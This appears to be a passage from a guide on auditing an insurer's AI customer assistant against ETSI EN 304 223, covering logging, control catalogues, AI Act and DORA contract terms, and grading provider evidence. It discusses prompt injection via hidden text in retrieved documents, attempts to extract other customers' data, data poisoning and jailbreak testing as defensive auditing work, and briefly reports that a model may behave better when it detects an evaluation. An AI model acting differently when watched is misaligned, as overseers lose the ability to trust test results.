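> For every request to the model, the platform team shall log the time, the session, the logged-in customer's number, the model version, the system prompt version, the identifier and version of each document retrieved, and each policy lookup with the policy number and whether the software allowed it. The team shall keep these records for 12 months in encrypted storage where its administrators cannot alter them, and shall delete the text of conversations after 90 days. Each month, it shall compare the number of logged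 requests with the number in the reseller's usage report and investigate any difference above 0.1%. To test this, the reviewer sends five messages to the live assistant at noted times, including one that asks for another test customer's policy, and asks the security team to reconstruct what the assistant did from the logs alone. The reviewer also repeats the comparison with the usage report for any two months the reviewer chooses. The insurer fails if the security team cannot reconstruct all five exchanges, if the counts differ by more than 0.1% without an investigation on file, or if an administrator can change a record.

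The usage report matters because the reseller produces it for its own purposes. If the insurer's logging failed for a weekend, the logs alone might look like those from a weekend with little use.

Customer and policy numbers are personal data, and ETSI says to log such data only where strictly necessary and to anonymise or obscure it. The insurer could replace the numbers with codes and keep the key elsewhere. It can't leave them out entirely, because then nobody could tell whose policy the assistant opened.

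The 90 days match the insurer's privacy notice. Keeping conversations for a year, like everything else, would have been simpler but would have made the notice false. As a result, an investigator who starts work in the fifth month won't have the customer's words. The log will still contain the estimate's identifier, and the investigator can read the white text if the insurer keeps old versions of the documents it searches. ETSI suggests such versioned snapshots for smaller collections.

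### What the ready-made catalogues let an auditor test

Writing requirements from scratch is slow, but the insurer might be able to avoid it by using one of the catalogues that several organisations publish. These catalogues differ greatly in how much they leave to the auditor's judgement.

The AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance is the most complete of them. The current version, 1.1, has auditing guidelines, released on 22 June 2026, with numbered steps for each control. Some controls would be hard to audit without them. Control AIS-11, for example, reads in full, "Establish security boundaries for agents." With the steps, the auditor at least knows to begin by checking the documentation to see whether the model supports agent-like behaviour, such as planning actions and calling other software, and then to evaluate safeguards such as refusals.

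The quality of the steps varies. For secure development, the auditor conducts interviews and then examines a sample. For input validation, the auditor has to confirm that the provider tests "regularly" and makes "proactive updates", which reintroduces vague wording. The steps rarely give numbers, apart from "at least annually". For vulnerability remediation, the Cloud Security Alliance has the auditor obtain the provider's own deadlines and then check a sample of tickets for timeliness, so a provider with a 180-day deadline would pass if it patched on day 179. An auditor using the matrix can establish that a process exists and ran, but has little basis for judging whether it was good enough.

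The insurer can still use the steps in the model provider edition as a list of questions for its own provider. For example, if the provider says it tests its models against attacks, the insurer can ask how the provider made sure the list of models was complete.

NIST's work is at a much earlier stage. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) came out as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and was open for comment until 30 January 2026. NIST received more than 1,400 comments, according to its *Discussion Essay* (2026). The draft takes the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework and adds considerations for AI. These can help a security manager set priorities, but an auditor can't fail an organisation for considering something badly. NIST held working sessions on the draft in the spring, but there was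 no sign of a later version by early December 2026.

NIST's control overlays should eventually be more useful to auditors. An overlay is a selection of controls from SP 800-53, adapted to one kind of system, and one of the five planned overlays covers assistants built on large language models. SP 800-53A already contains assessment procedures for the underlying controls, so an auditor would start with the blanks, the methods and the statements to mark. So far, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026. The outline is for predictive AI, which isn't what the insurer uses, and in it NIST (2026) was still asking readers how detailed the overlays should be.

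NIST has renamed both projects after an executive order of 29 September 2026 required US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The profile is now the Cyber SI Profile, and the overlays, formerly COSAiS, are now COSIS.

The AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) comes from OWASP, a non-profit best known for web security. Each requirement begins "Verify that" and describes a technical property of the system, and OWASP sorts the requirements into three levels of rigour. An engineer can test many of them directly, which makes the standard a good complement to the Alliance's matrix. It is less useful for deciding whether a control worked all year, or whether anybody vetted the provider. Volunteers were still drafting the text in public during 2025, so an insurer that cites it should record the release or the date of its copy.

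| Catalogue | Status in early December 2026 | What an auditor can test with it | What the insurer has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Controls Matrix | Version 1.1, with auditing guidelines of June 2026 | Whether processes exist and ran during the period | Thresholds and definitions of failure |
| Cyber AI Profile (now Cyber SI Profile) | Preliminary draft of December 2025 | Very little | Nearly everything |
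| Control overlays (now COSIS) | Concept paper and one outline | Nothing specific to AI yet | The AI controls themselves |
| AISVS | In draft during 2025, so check for the current release | Technical properties of the system on the day | Records over time, supplier checks |

For now, the insurer would do best to keep EN 304 223 as its list of requirements, take audit steps for its processes from the Alliance and for its software from OWASP, and set the thresholds itself.

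### ETSI's missing conformance specification

ETSI intends TS 104 216, "Conformance assessment for AI (EN 304 223)", to address this. In the European Standard, ETSI describes it in the present tense as providing guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems against the provisions. In January 2026, however, the public-sector news site wired-gov reported that it was still in development. No published version was visible by early December 2026, although one released in the last few weeks would be easy to miss.

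Its requirements for organisations are therefore unknown beyond that description. It may set thresholds or leave them to the organisation, as the Alliance largely does. ETSI lists it among the standard's informative references, which may help readers but "are not required for conformance". So even after publication, an insurer could claim to meet EN 304 223 without having used it.

Until the specification appears, anyone who claims or certifies conformance is applying their own criteria. The insurer should give its auditor its requirements along with the claim, and label each requirement with the provision it comes from. When the specification appears, the insurer can then replace its criteria one at a time.

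### Paperwork and new attacks

A security engineer might object that requirements like these reward paperwork. The supplier risk manager can carefully grade 31 answers while the model remains easy to manipulate. The evaluation suite may also do harm, because a team that knows the tests will fix only the weaknesses they cover, while attackers try things that nobody had thought of when the insurer wrote the suite.

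New attacks quickly overtake fixed lists. EN 304 223 includes the 2023 edition of NIST's catalogue of attacks on machine learning among its references for threat modelling. NIST has since produced a 2025 edition and, in November 2026, released a draft of the next (NIST, 2026), which focuses on attacks on AI agents and indexes them separately. An insurer that copied the reference from the standard would be using a list two editions behind the draft to check an assistant that can look up policies.

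The insurer can address much of this by making the search for new attacks a separate requirement. Provision 5.2.5-2.1 already recommends independent security testers. The insurer could require outside testers who have never seen the evaluation suite to spend five working days every six months trying to extract another customer's data from the assistant.

If the insurer fails whenever the testers succeed, it has a reason to hire bad testers. It is better to fail the insurer if the testers had less time or access than the requirement specified, if a serious weakness is still open after 14 days, or if the attack that exposed the weakness isn't in the suite by the next run.

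Threat modelling can also be written as a testable requirement. Under 5.1.3-1.1, organisations must address the security risks of each new setting or configuration option. The insurer could also require a review whenever NIST publishes the final version of a new edition of its attack catalogue. Within 30 days of either event, and before any new setting goes live, the team would record for each type of attack whether it applies to the assistant, which control deals with it and which test covers it. The auditor would choose five attacks from the catalogue, check their entries and try one of the attacks, because a complete threat model can still be wrong.

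The objection is partly right, because every requirement takes time to write and more time to satisfy. The insurer has no reason to rewrite all 72 provisions in eight parts. It can leave the recommendation to circulate security news through several channels as it is, and should focus on the provisions that protect customers' data, the policy lookup and the choice of model.

A requirement also cannot test for an attack that nobody has discovered. ETSI acknowledges in provision 5.1.3-4 that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. An auditor can only check whether the insurer would notice such an attack and could work out afterwards what happened, which depends mostly on the logs.

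## Securing a right to evidence in law and contract

The insurer's supplier risk manager now has questions on 31 provisions to send to suppliers. EN 304 223 is a voluntary standard, so a model provider that never claimed to follow it can ignore them. Two EU laws give the insurer a stronger basis for asking. The AI Act entitles companies that build on a general-purpose model to some information about it. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lists what a financial firm's contracts with its technology suppliers must contain. The insurer has to negotiate for anything these laws don't cover.

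### What model providers owe under the AI Act

The assistant uses a general-purpose AI model, which can perform many different tasks and form part of many different systems. The European Commission's *Article 53* page has the current wording of the duties on companies that supply such models. Paragraph 1(b) requires them to keep documentation up to date and make it available to "providers of AI systems" that intend to integrate the model. The insurer sells no software, but it built the assistant and put it into service under its own name, so the Act treats it as the provider of an AI system as well as a deployer. Paragraph 1(b) doesn't mention a contract, so the insurer can write directly to the model provider even though it buys access through a reseller.

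The documentation must give the insurer a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and enable the insurer to meet its own duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy (the provider's rules on what customers may do with it), release date, architecture and number of parameters. The provider must also describe the type and provenance of its training, testing and validation data, and how it curated that data.

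The item on data helps the insurer most, because ETSI only recommends that developers pass this information on. Providers must also publish a summary of the content they used for training. The insurer could not tell from either document whether somebody had poisoned the data, but would learn what kinds of source an attacker could have reached.

Annex XII doesn't mention security tests. The provider has to document its testing process and evaluation results, but it must share that documentation only with national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, and only when they ask. The insurer has a decent argument that a weakness to prompt injection is a limitation of the model, so nobody can have a good understanding of the model without knowing about it. However, the provider could respond with one sentence admitting that the model sometimes follows instructions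 in retrieved documents, and withhold the details as a trade secret.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets a standard format for this information. Signing the code is voluntary and is one way for a provider to show that it complies with Article 53. A signatory completes a Model Documentation Form that marks each item as meant for the AI Office, for national authorities or for companies building on the model. Signatories also agree to answer those companies' justified requests for further information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. The manager should request the completed items meant for such companies and specify the exact model version. A provider that hasn't signed owes the same information but can present it differently.

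If the provider doesn't reply, the insurer can complain to the AI Office under Article 89. The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026, but a complaint is a slow way to get a document the insurer needs before it signs.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI did not change these dates. They entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

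The insurer could lose this right if it moved to an open-weight model. The duty to supply documentation doesn't cover models released under a free and open-source licence whose weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless they fall into the Act's "systemic risk" category, which is for the most capable models. Developers of exempt models must still publish the training summary.

### The written agreement for high-risk systems

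The Act goes further for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring and CV-sorting software as examples. In insurance, the category covers assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health cover. An assistant that answers questions about burst pipes is not high-risk, but it would become so if the insurer let it work out what a customer pays for health insurance.

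In that case, Article 25(4) would require a written agreement between the insurer and its suppliers that specifies the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the insurer needs to comply with the Act. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page includes AI models among the things supplied, which the original didn't. According to the explainer *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendments postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for listed uses such as credit scoring, and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products.

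The agreement might not provide much, even for a high-risk system. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that the Act doesn't specify what the parties must exchange, and that a company that reaches a model through a cloud service may have no contract with the model's developer. The insurer is in this position. Schnurr also warns that suppliers may avoid high-risk customers if the duty to share looks uncertain or excessive. This warning suits Microsoft, which sells access to models and supported the series in which the paper appeared. It is still plausible, because a provider can forbid high-risk uses in its terms.

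Article 25(2) contains a more useful list. When a company turns someone else's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. A provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk use doesn't have to supply any of this. But the insurer can still copy the list into its own contract for an assistant that isn't high-risk.

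### What DORA requires in the contract

DORA (full text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers contracts for information and communication technology (ICT) services, which almost certainly include access to a hosted model. Article 28 requires the insurer to carry out due diligence on the supplier and assess the risks before signing. The insurer may only use suppliers that comply with appropriate information security standards, and it must enter every such contract in a register that its supervisor can inspect. If the contract supports a critical or important function, Article 29 also requires the insurer to consider how easily it could replace the supplier.

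That phrase also determines which of the two lists in Article 30 applies. Broadly, a function is critical or important if its failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, its services or its compliance with financial law.

| Subject | Every ICT contract | Added for critical or important functions |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Full description, with service levels | Precise performance targets |
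| Data | Places of processing and storage, notice before these change, confidentiality, return of data | Nothing further |
| Incidents and changes | Help with incidents, free or at a price set in advance | Notice of developments that could materially affect the service |
| Audit | Cooperation with the firm's supervisors | Unrestricted access, inspection and audit by the firm, its appointed auditor and its supervisors |
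| Security | Conditions for joining the firm's security training | Suitable security measures, tested contingency plans, a part in the firm's threat-led penetration tests |
| Exit | Termination rights and notice periods | A transition period in which the service continues |

Threat-led penetration tests are controlled attacks on live systems that imitate the methods of real attackers.

Only the right-hand column includes the audit right, so much depends on how the insurer classifies the assistant. If the call centre can take over within an hour, the insurer can reasonably say that the assistant supports no critical function. It can no longer say so if it later closes half the call centre and takes most claims through the assistant. Because the insurer makes the classification itself, it has an incentive to choose the one that avoids a difficult negotiation. It should write down its reasons,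 including how many customers the call centre could serve on a bad day, and reassess the classification whenever the assistant gets a new task.

For critical functions, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) sets out how a firm can use its audit right. The firm can send its own auditors, appoint others, or join a pooled audit, in which several customers of the same supplier share one team. It can also use certificates and the supplier's audit reports, but it may not rely on these alone over time. Before using them, it must check that they cover the systems and controls it considers most important and that the auditors tested whether those controls worked in practice. It also needs a contractual right to request a wider scope and to carry out its own audits.

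An audit right under DORA may not cover the evidence the insurer lacks most. The contract terms concern the supplier's performance of a service, such as its availability and data protection. An auditor with "unrestricted rights" to inspect that service could ask who can read stored conversations. It is much less clear that the auditor could demand the training data of a model that the provider finished a year before the contract began. If the insurer wants access to such records, the contract should name them.

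The reseller complicates this further. A 2025 regulation on subcontracting, also on EUR-Lex, lets a supplier subcontract a critical service only if the subcontractor grants the financial firm the same rights of access and inspection as the supplier does. The supplier must also announce material changes to its subcontracting and wait until the firm approves them or the notice period ends without an objection. If the reseller forwards customers' questions to the model provider's own service, the provider looks like a subcontractor, and these rules help the insurer a lot. If the reseller runs a copy of the model on its own machines, the provider can argue that it only licensed files and is not a subcontractor. The insurer should ask which arrangement applies before its lawyers start drafting.

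### Whether supervisors already oversee the model provider

European financial supervisors can designate a technology supplier as critical and oversee it directly. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they chose the first suppliers using the registers of contracts that financial firms keep. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) contains 19 suppliers, including the European companies through which Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services. All three groups also develop their own models. Specialist model developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI aren't on the list.

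Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that dedicated AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future (Business Quarter, *European regulators consider direct AI supervision*, 2026), but there is no timetable.

Designation would be of limited help to the insurer. The lead overseer can request information, inspect the supplier and issue recommendations, but the supplier's customers don't receive what it learns. Financial firms also remain responsible for the risks from their suppliers. If the insurer's reseller is on the list, the manager can record that as one reason for confidence in the reseller's general risk management, but not as evidence about the model.

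### The clauses to negotiate

Suppose the insurer has classified the assistant as supporting no critical function, so it has to negotiate for most of the items in the right-hand column. The reseller sends its standard terms, which, like the insurer, are invented for this example.

| Clause | Reseller's first draft | What the insurer asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Security certificates on request | The Annex XII documentation and a summary of security tests for each model version |
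| Audit | None | A place in a yearly pooled audit, and an audit of its own after a serious incident |
| Model changes | The reseller may update the service at any time | 60 days' notice |
| Incidents | Prompt notice of personal data breaches | Notice within 24 hours of unauthorised access to conversations or tampering with the model |
| Subcontractors | A list on a web page | 30 days' notice of changes and a right to object |
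| Data use | No training on customers' data, except to improve safety | No training for any purpose, deletion within 90 days |
| Security tests | No attempts to bypass safeguards | Permission for the insurer and its outside testers |
| Exit | Either side may end the contract with 30 days' notice | Six months' further access to the same version, then deletion of all data |

The manager should go through the current version of the real terms in the same way, clause by clause. Comparing two or three candidate providers is enough. Contracts for online services often link to other documents, such as the acceptable use policy, on web pages that the supplier may be free to edit later. The manager should therefore save dated copies of the terms and all linked documents. The contract should fix those versions, or at least let the insurer leave if a change makes its position worse.

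Under "documents", the insurer can turn ETSI's recommendations into obligations. A clause on security tests might read:

> For each model version, the reseller shall obtain from the model provider a summary of the security tests carried out before release, and shall give it to the insurer in confidence. The summary shall state the types of attack, the number of attempts, what counted as a failure, the results and any unresolved weakness. If the insurer has not received the summary within 30 days of asking for it, the insurer may end the contract without a fee.

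The last sentence gives the reseller a reason to press the provider. The promise of confidentiality addresses the provider's concern about helping attackers. Beyond listing what the summary must contain, the contract can do little to ensure its quality.

For model changes, the important part is the definition:

> The reseller shall give 60 days' written notice before anyone changes, replaces or withdraws the model version named in the order. A change includes any alteration to the weights, to instructions that the provider adds to the insurer's requests, or to filters on inputs and outputs. An urgent security fix may go live at once if the reseller describes it to the insurer on the same day.

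Without the second sentence, the provider could loosen a filter, keep the version name and truthfully say that the model hadn't changed. DORA's notice term would probably not cover this even for a critical function, because it concerns the provider's ability to deliver the agreed service levels, and a service can meet those while giving different answers. The 60 days give the insurer time to run its evaluation suite and adjust the system prompt before customers use the new version. The exception is there so that a known vulnerability doesn't stay open for two months.

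The insurer needs permission for security tests because its testers will act like attackers, trying to make the assistant ignore its instructions, possibly hundreds of times in an afternoon. Under the reseller's draft this is a breach of contract, and if an automated system suspended the account, the live assistant would stop working too. The insurer should ask for a separate test account that the reseller agrees not to suspend over these tests. The permission should name outside testers and specify whether the insurer may share their findings with its auditor. In return, the insurer can agree to attack only its own assistant and to report any weakness in the model privately.

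The draft's data-use exception for improving safety could allow staff to read conversations and add some of them to a training set. Any copies kept beyond 90 days would also break the promise in the insurer's privacy notice. If the provider insists on keeping flagged conversations to investigate abuse, the insurer could accept that for a fixed period and correct the notice. The clause also has to bind the model provider, because a promise from the reseller alone covers only the reseller's own machines.

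A right to leave a provider is of little use if the insurer has no alternative. For critical functions, DORA requires firms to document an exit plan and test it periodically, and the same idea works on a small scale here. Once a year, the platform team could run the evaluation suite with a second provider's model in place of the first. If the second model fails badly, the insurer knows that switching would take more than changing an address in the gateway, and can ask for a longer transition period.

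### What a small customer can get

An insurer that spends a few thousand euros a month on a model is unlikely to get much of its wording into a large supplier's contract, and it may have few alternative suppliers. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (November 2026) reported on European Central Bank research into financial firms' growing reliance on a small number of AI providers. The bank was concerned about financial stability, but the same concentration also weakens each customer's negotiating position.

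DORA offsets some of this weakness because every financial firm in the EU has to ask its suppliers for the same terms. A supplier that refuses them can't lawfully win business that supports critical functions. The big cloud companies on the supervisors' list have so many financial customers that they have probably discussed these terms hundreds of times. The manager should therefore ask for the reseller's standard addendum for financial firms before sending a draft. It may contain audit rights that the insurer would not have won alone, and the reseller may offer it even for a function that isn't critical.

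An insurer that buys through a reseller may get better terms on data location, incident help and exit than the model provider would offer a customer of its size. But it loses a direct claim against the provider, which holds the evidence about the model. The reseller can pass on test summaries only if its own contract with the provider entitles it to receive them. The manager should ask to see the matching clause in that contract, with the prices blacked out. If the reseller won't show it, the next best thing is a signed letter from the provider confirming the point. Otherwise the reseller may have promised evidence it can't deliver, which could leave the insurer with a claim for compensation instead of the evidence it needs.

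Several insurers could jointly request clauses that no provider will grant to one small customer. A pooled audit spreads the cost, and the provider has to host one visit instead of twenty. This takes months to organise and needs a willing trade association or a large insurer to lead it, so it suits the renewal better than the first contract.

### After a refusal

In his guide to the British Code, Sotiropoulos has a chatbot developer change provider when the first one will not put data protections in the contract. Switching is the right response to that refusal because a competitor can fairly easily promise not to train on customers' conversations, and breaking that promise could harm customers directly. Switching works best early. A developer that has spent six months tuning its prompts to one model will find reasons to accept the refusal, so the manager should put the most important clauses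 to at least two providers before the engineers choose one.

Changing provider solves less when every provider refuses. This is more likely with detailed security findings and records of training data, which all of them have reasons to protect. The insurer then has several options:

- It can send the model less. If the orchestration software replaces names and policy numbers with codes before each request, a weak clause on data use matters less, although a customer can still type personal details into the chat.
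- It can give the assistant less to do. Without the policy lookup, a manipulated model could still give bad advice about cover, but it could no longer open anyone's records.
- It can run an open-weight model itself, which settles the dispute over customers' data but not the one over training records.
- It can accept the refusal under the exception in its own due diligence requirement.

The last option isn't available if the assistant starts to support a critical function and DORA requires the missing clause, because the chief risk officer can accept a risk on the insurer's behalf but can't waive the law. The insurer would then have to find another supplier or keep the assistant out of that function.

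Whichever option the insurer chooses, the manager should get the refusal in writing. An auditor can't examine what a sales representative said on the phone, but an email that names the clause and gives a reason supports the grade of "missing". The email is also useful at renewal, when the provider may have changed its policy and the person who took the call may have left.

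## Judging the documents a model provider supplies

Suppose the negotiation goes reasonably well, and the reseller sends the supplier risk manager a folder. It contains a long system card, a summary of the training data, a list of components, two pages on security tests, a link to a vulnerability disclosure policy and a safety framework. The manager would grade nearly all of this "documented" under the insurer's due diligence requirement. That grade doesn't distinguish a provider's own figures from an outside tester's report, so the manager needs a finer scale.

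### Four grades of evidence

The new scale keeps "missing" for questions without an answer, shortens "stated without evidence" to "asserted", and splits "documented" into three grades.

| Grade | What the manager has | Example: resistance to prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted by the provider | A statement without a method or results | "Our model is highly resistant to prompt injection" |
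| Documented in detail | The provider's account of the version, method, number of attempts and results | The provider tried 400 hostile documents ten times each, and 2% of attempts succeeded |
| Checked by a third party | A named outsider's report on what it checked and how | A security firm ran its own attacks on the same version |
| Reproducible by the deployer | The test material and settings | The insurer runs the 400 documents itself and gets a similar rate |

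Each grade applies to a single claim, because one system card can contain claims of all four kinds. The grade reflects the strength of the evidence, not how good the result is. A documented failure rate of 2% gives the insurer more information than an asserted rate of zero. An outsider's endorsement that gives no method still counts only as an assertion.

A reader could easily grade one claim in OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra too generously. OpenAI writes that the model is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. It bases this on offline tests and on internal and external jailbreak testing. On its own, the passage is an assertion, because it names the kinds of evidence but doesn't show how often attacks succeeded against either model.

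The manager should also record whether the claim concerns the model version the insurer uses and a threat the insurer faces. For example, a well-tested claim about biological weapons doesn't show whether the assistant will leak a policy.

### Model and system cards

A model card describes a model's intended uses and limitations and how its developer evaluated it. A system card covers the model and the safeguards around it. Either can support ETSI's recommendations that developers document limitations, guardrails and potential failure modes (5.2.4-1.1) and share their test findings (5.2.5-3). The insurer can also use a card when writing its guidance for customers on the assistant's limits (5.3.1-2.1).

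The manager first has to check which product each result is about. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The same test may therefore give different results on the two. The labels in a system card can also be wrong when it is first published. Two days after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections and corrected a reported setting for one test. The manager should save a dated copy of the card and look for a changelog before each review.

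Suppose the insurer's model is Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic released version 5.2 on 9 November 2026, but an insurer still running 5.1 needs the 5.1 card, from September. The table uses the scale to grade five claims from that card's executive summary. METR is an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models.

| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| METR's testing was consistent with Anthropic's assessment of the model's ability to do AI research | Checked by a third party | A named outsider ran tests, though the manager should read METR's own account before keeping this grade |
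| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low, no longer "very low" | Documented in detail | Anthropic refers readers to a risk report from August 2026 for the reasons, but no test could settle the judgement |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model Anthropic has released | Asserted | The summary doesn't define "overall" |
| Both match or exceed Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal cyber evaluations | Asserted | Detailed scores would raise this to "documented", but outsiders can't repeat tests they don't have |
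| Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber evaluations in the card | Documented in detail | Anthropic names the tests and reports results, but the insurer can't repeat them without access to Mythos |

The manager would revise these provisional grades after reading the chapters behind the summary. None of the five claims helps much with the insurer's main worry. Three concern how well the model can attack other systems, but a model that is good at finding software flaws could still follow instructions in white text in a repair firm's estimate. The manager should go straight to the results on prompt injection. The contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a commentary on the 5.2 card, places them in the card's chapter on agentic safety.

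Even detailed results may not predict how a model behaves with customers. For the 5.2 card, Anthropic looked for signs inside the model that it was treating an automated audit as a test. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge linked those signs to a specific choice the model made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. If the model behaves better when it detects a test, the audit results are too favourable. The insurer can't check whether this happens, because doing so would require looking inside the model.

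A card also can't cover the insurer's system prompt, documents and policy lookup, which the provider has never seen.

### Training-data summaries

A training-data summary lists the kinds of source used to train a model, such as web pages, licensed collections and users' conversations. It partly supports provision 5.2.4-2, on documenting public training data, but is not detailed enough for 5.2.4-2.1, which recommends recording the address of each scraped page and the date and time of collection.

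ETSI wants those details because developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. If researchers report that someone has poisoned a website, the developer can then look up whether it used the site. The manager can test whether the provider is able to do this, without seeing the data, by sending it a few web addresses and asking whether the training data included pages from them and how long the check took. The answer is still an assertion, but a provider that can't answer probably doesn't have usable records.

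Few companies publish much about their data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their main model. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Two people scored each indicator separately, agreeing 89% of the time, and the companies could then respond. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. On the properties of training data, such as its size and languages, the average was 15%, and eight companies scored zero. Only IBM disclosed its sources of licensed data.

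The index measures disclosure, not security. A company could earn the point for data retention by publishing a policy of keeping everything for ten years. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably better, so the score also partly measures effort. The average fell from 58 in 2024, but the fall is hard to interpret because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same and 55 were new. This is still the latest edition, and the models it covers, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, are several releases old.

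Open-weight developers don't reliably document their training data either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software that make up an AI system. It works like the ingredients lists on ready meals, which a shop can search when a supplier recalls a batch of peanuts, instead of opening every packet.

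Here is part of an invented CycloneDX bill of materials for the insurer's assistant, with the hash shortened. It assumes that the insurer downloaded the embedding model and runs it itself.

```json
"components": [
  {
    "type": "machine-learning-model",
    "name": "example-chat",
    "version": "2026-09-15",
    "supplier": { "name": "Example Model Company" }
  },
  {
    "type": "machine-learning-model",
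    "name": "example-embed",
    "version": "2.1",
    "supplier": { "name": "Example Search Lab" },
    "licenses": [ { "license": { "id": "Apache-2.0" } } ],
    "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c41..." } ],
    "modelCard": {
      "modelParameters": {
        "datasets": [
          { "type": "dataset", "name": "public-question-pairs-v3" }
        ]
      }
    }
  },
  {
    "type": "data",
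    "name": "policy-wordings",
    "version": "2026-11-02"
  },
  {
    "type": "library",
    "name": "example-orchestrator",
    "version": "4.2.0",
    "purl": "pkg:pypi/example-orchestrator@4.2.0"
  }
]
```

The first component is the hosted model that answers customers. The second is the embedding model for document search, listed with its licence, hash and training dataset. The third is the collection of documents the assistant searches. The last is an outside software library, whose "purl" is a standard address that vulnerability scanners use to look up known flaws. A full bill would also record the dependencies between components.

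Suppose researchers report that somebody has poisoned the dataset "public-question-pairs-v3". The insurer searches its bills of materials and learns within a minute that its document search depends on that dataset. The search finds nothing under the hosted model, but that entry lists no datasets, so the model may still have been trained on the poisoned one.

The hosted model's entry lists only the provider's name and the version because the insurer knows nothing else for certain. A tool can compute a hash or read settings only if it has the model's files, and the provider may not have published the model's other details. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* (2026) lists the number of parameters, the architecture, the training data and the training methods as undisclosed for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Even the model's name may refer to more than one model. Mozilla notes that rankings score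 Fable 5 as a deployed system with fallbacks, which means another model may answer some requests.

The insurer would do better to ask the provider, in confidence, for its own bill of materials than to copy the provider's public statements into the empty fields, because copied statements would still be assertions. The insurer can then link to the provider's bill from its own, using the CycloneDX external reference type for this purpose.

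A bill of materials supports the provisions on asset inventories (5.2.1-1) and secure supply chains (5.2.3-1), but it doesn't prove that the list is complete or that anything on it is secure. An auditor can check the insurer's software entries against the packages installed on the live system, but can't check the provider's bill this way.

### CycloneDX and SPDX

The other widely used format is SPDX. Both began as formats for ordinary software and later added fields for AI.

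| | CycloneDX | SPDX |
|---|---|---|
| Who maintains it | OWASP, with Ecma International as the standards body | The Linux Foundation |
| Original purpose | Finding vulnerable components | Tracking software licences |
| First version with AI fields | 1.5 (2023) | 3.0 (2024) |
| How it describes a model | As a component with a model card inside it | As a package, linked to separate dataset packages by relationships such as "trainedOn" |
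| Where it works well | One list of an application's software, models and outside services | Tracing many models back to shared datasets |

CycloneDX suits the insurer slightly better, because the insurer's security team mostly wants to know which parts of one application have known flaws. CycloneDX can also list outside services, which arguably describes a hosted model more accurately than listing it as a component. A company that trains dozens of models might prefer SPDX's explicit links. Neither format can supply facts that the provider withholds, so the insurer shouldn't spend long on the choice and should use whichever format its vulnerability scanner reads.

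### How complete the bills are in practice

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tested what a tool can extract from public model pages. They started with 2.9 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. An OWASP tool then generated a CycloneDX bill of materials for each model and scored the bill's completeness out of 100.

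The average score was 54, which makes the files look better than they are. Every file earned full marks for basic structure, and the tool also gave points for names and links, so no file scored below 46.6. The highest score was 68.7. On average, files earned only 19.5% of the available marks on the fields for model-card information.

| Field | Share of bills that contain it |
|---|---|
| Name and version | 100% |
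| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risk assessment | 10% |
| A description with meaningful content | 0.2% |

Nearly every bill had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. An auditor who checks only whether the field is filled in would miss the placeholders.

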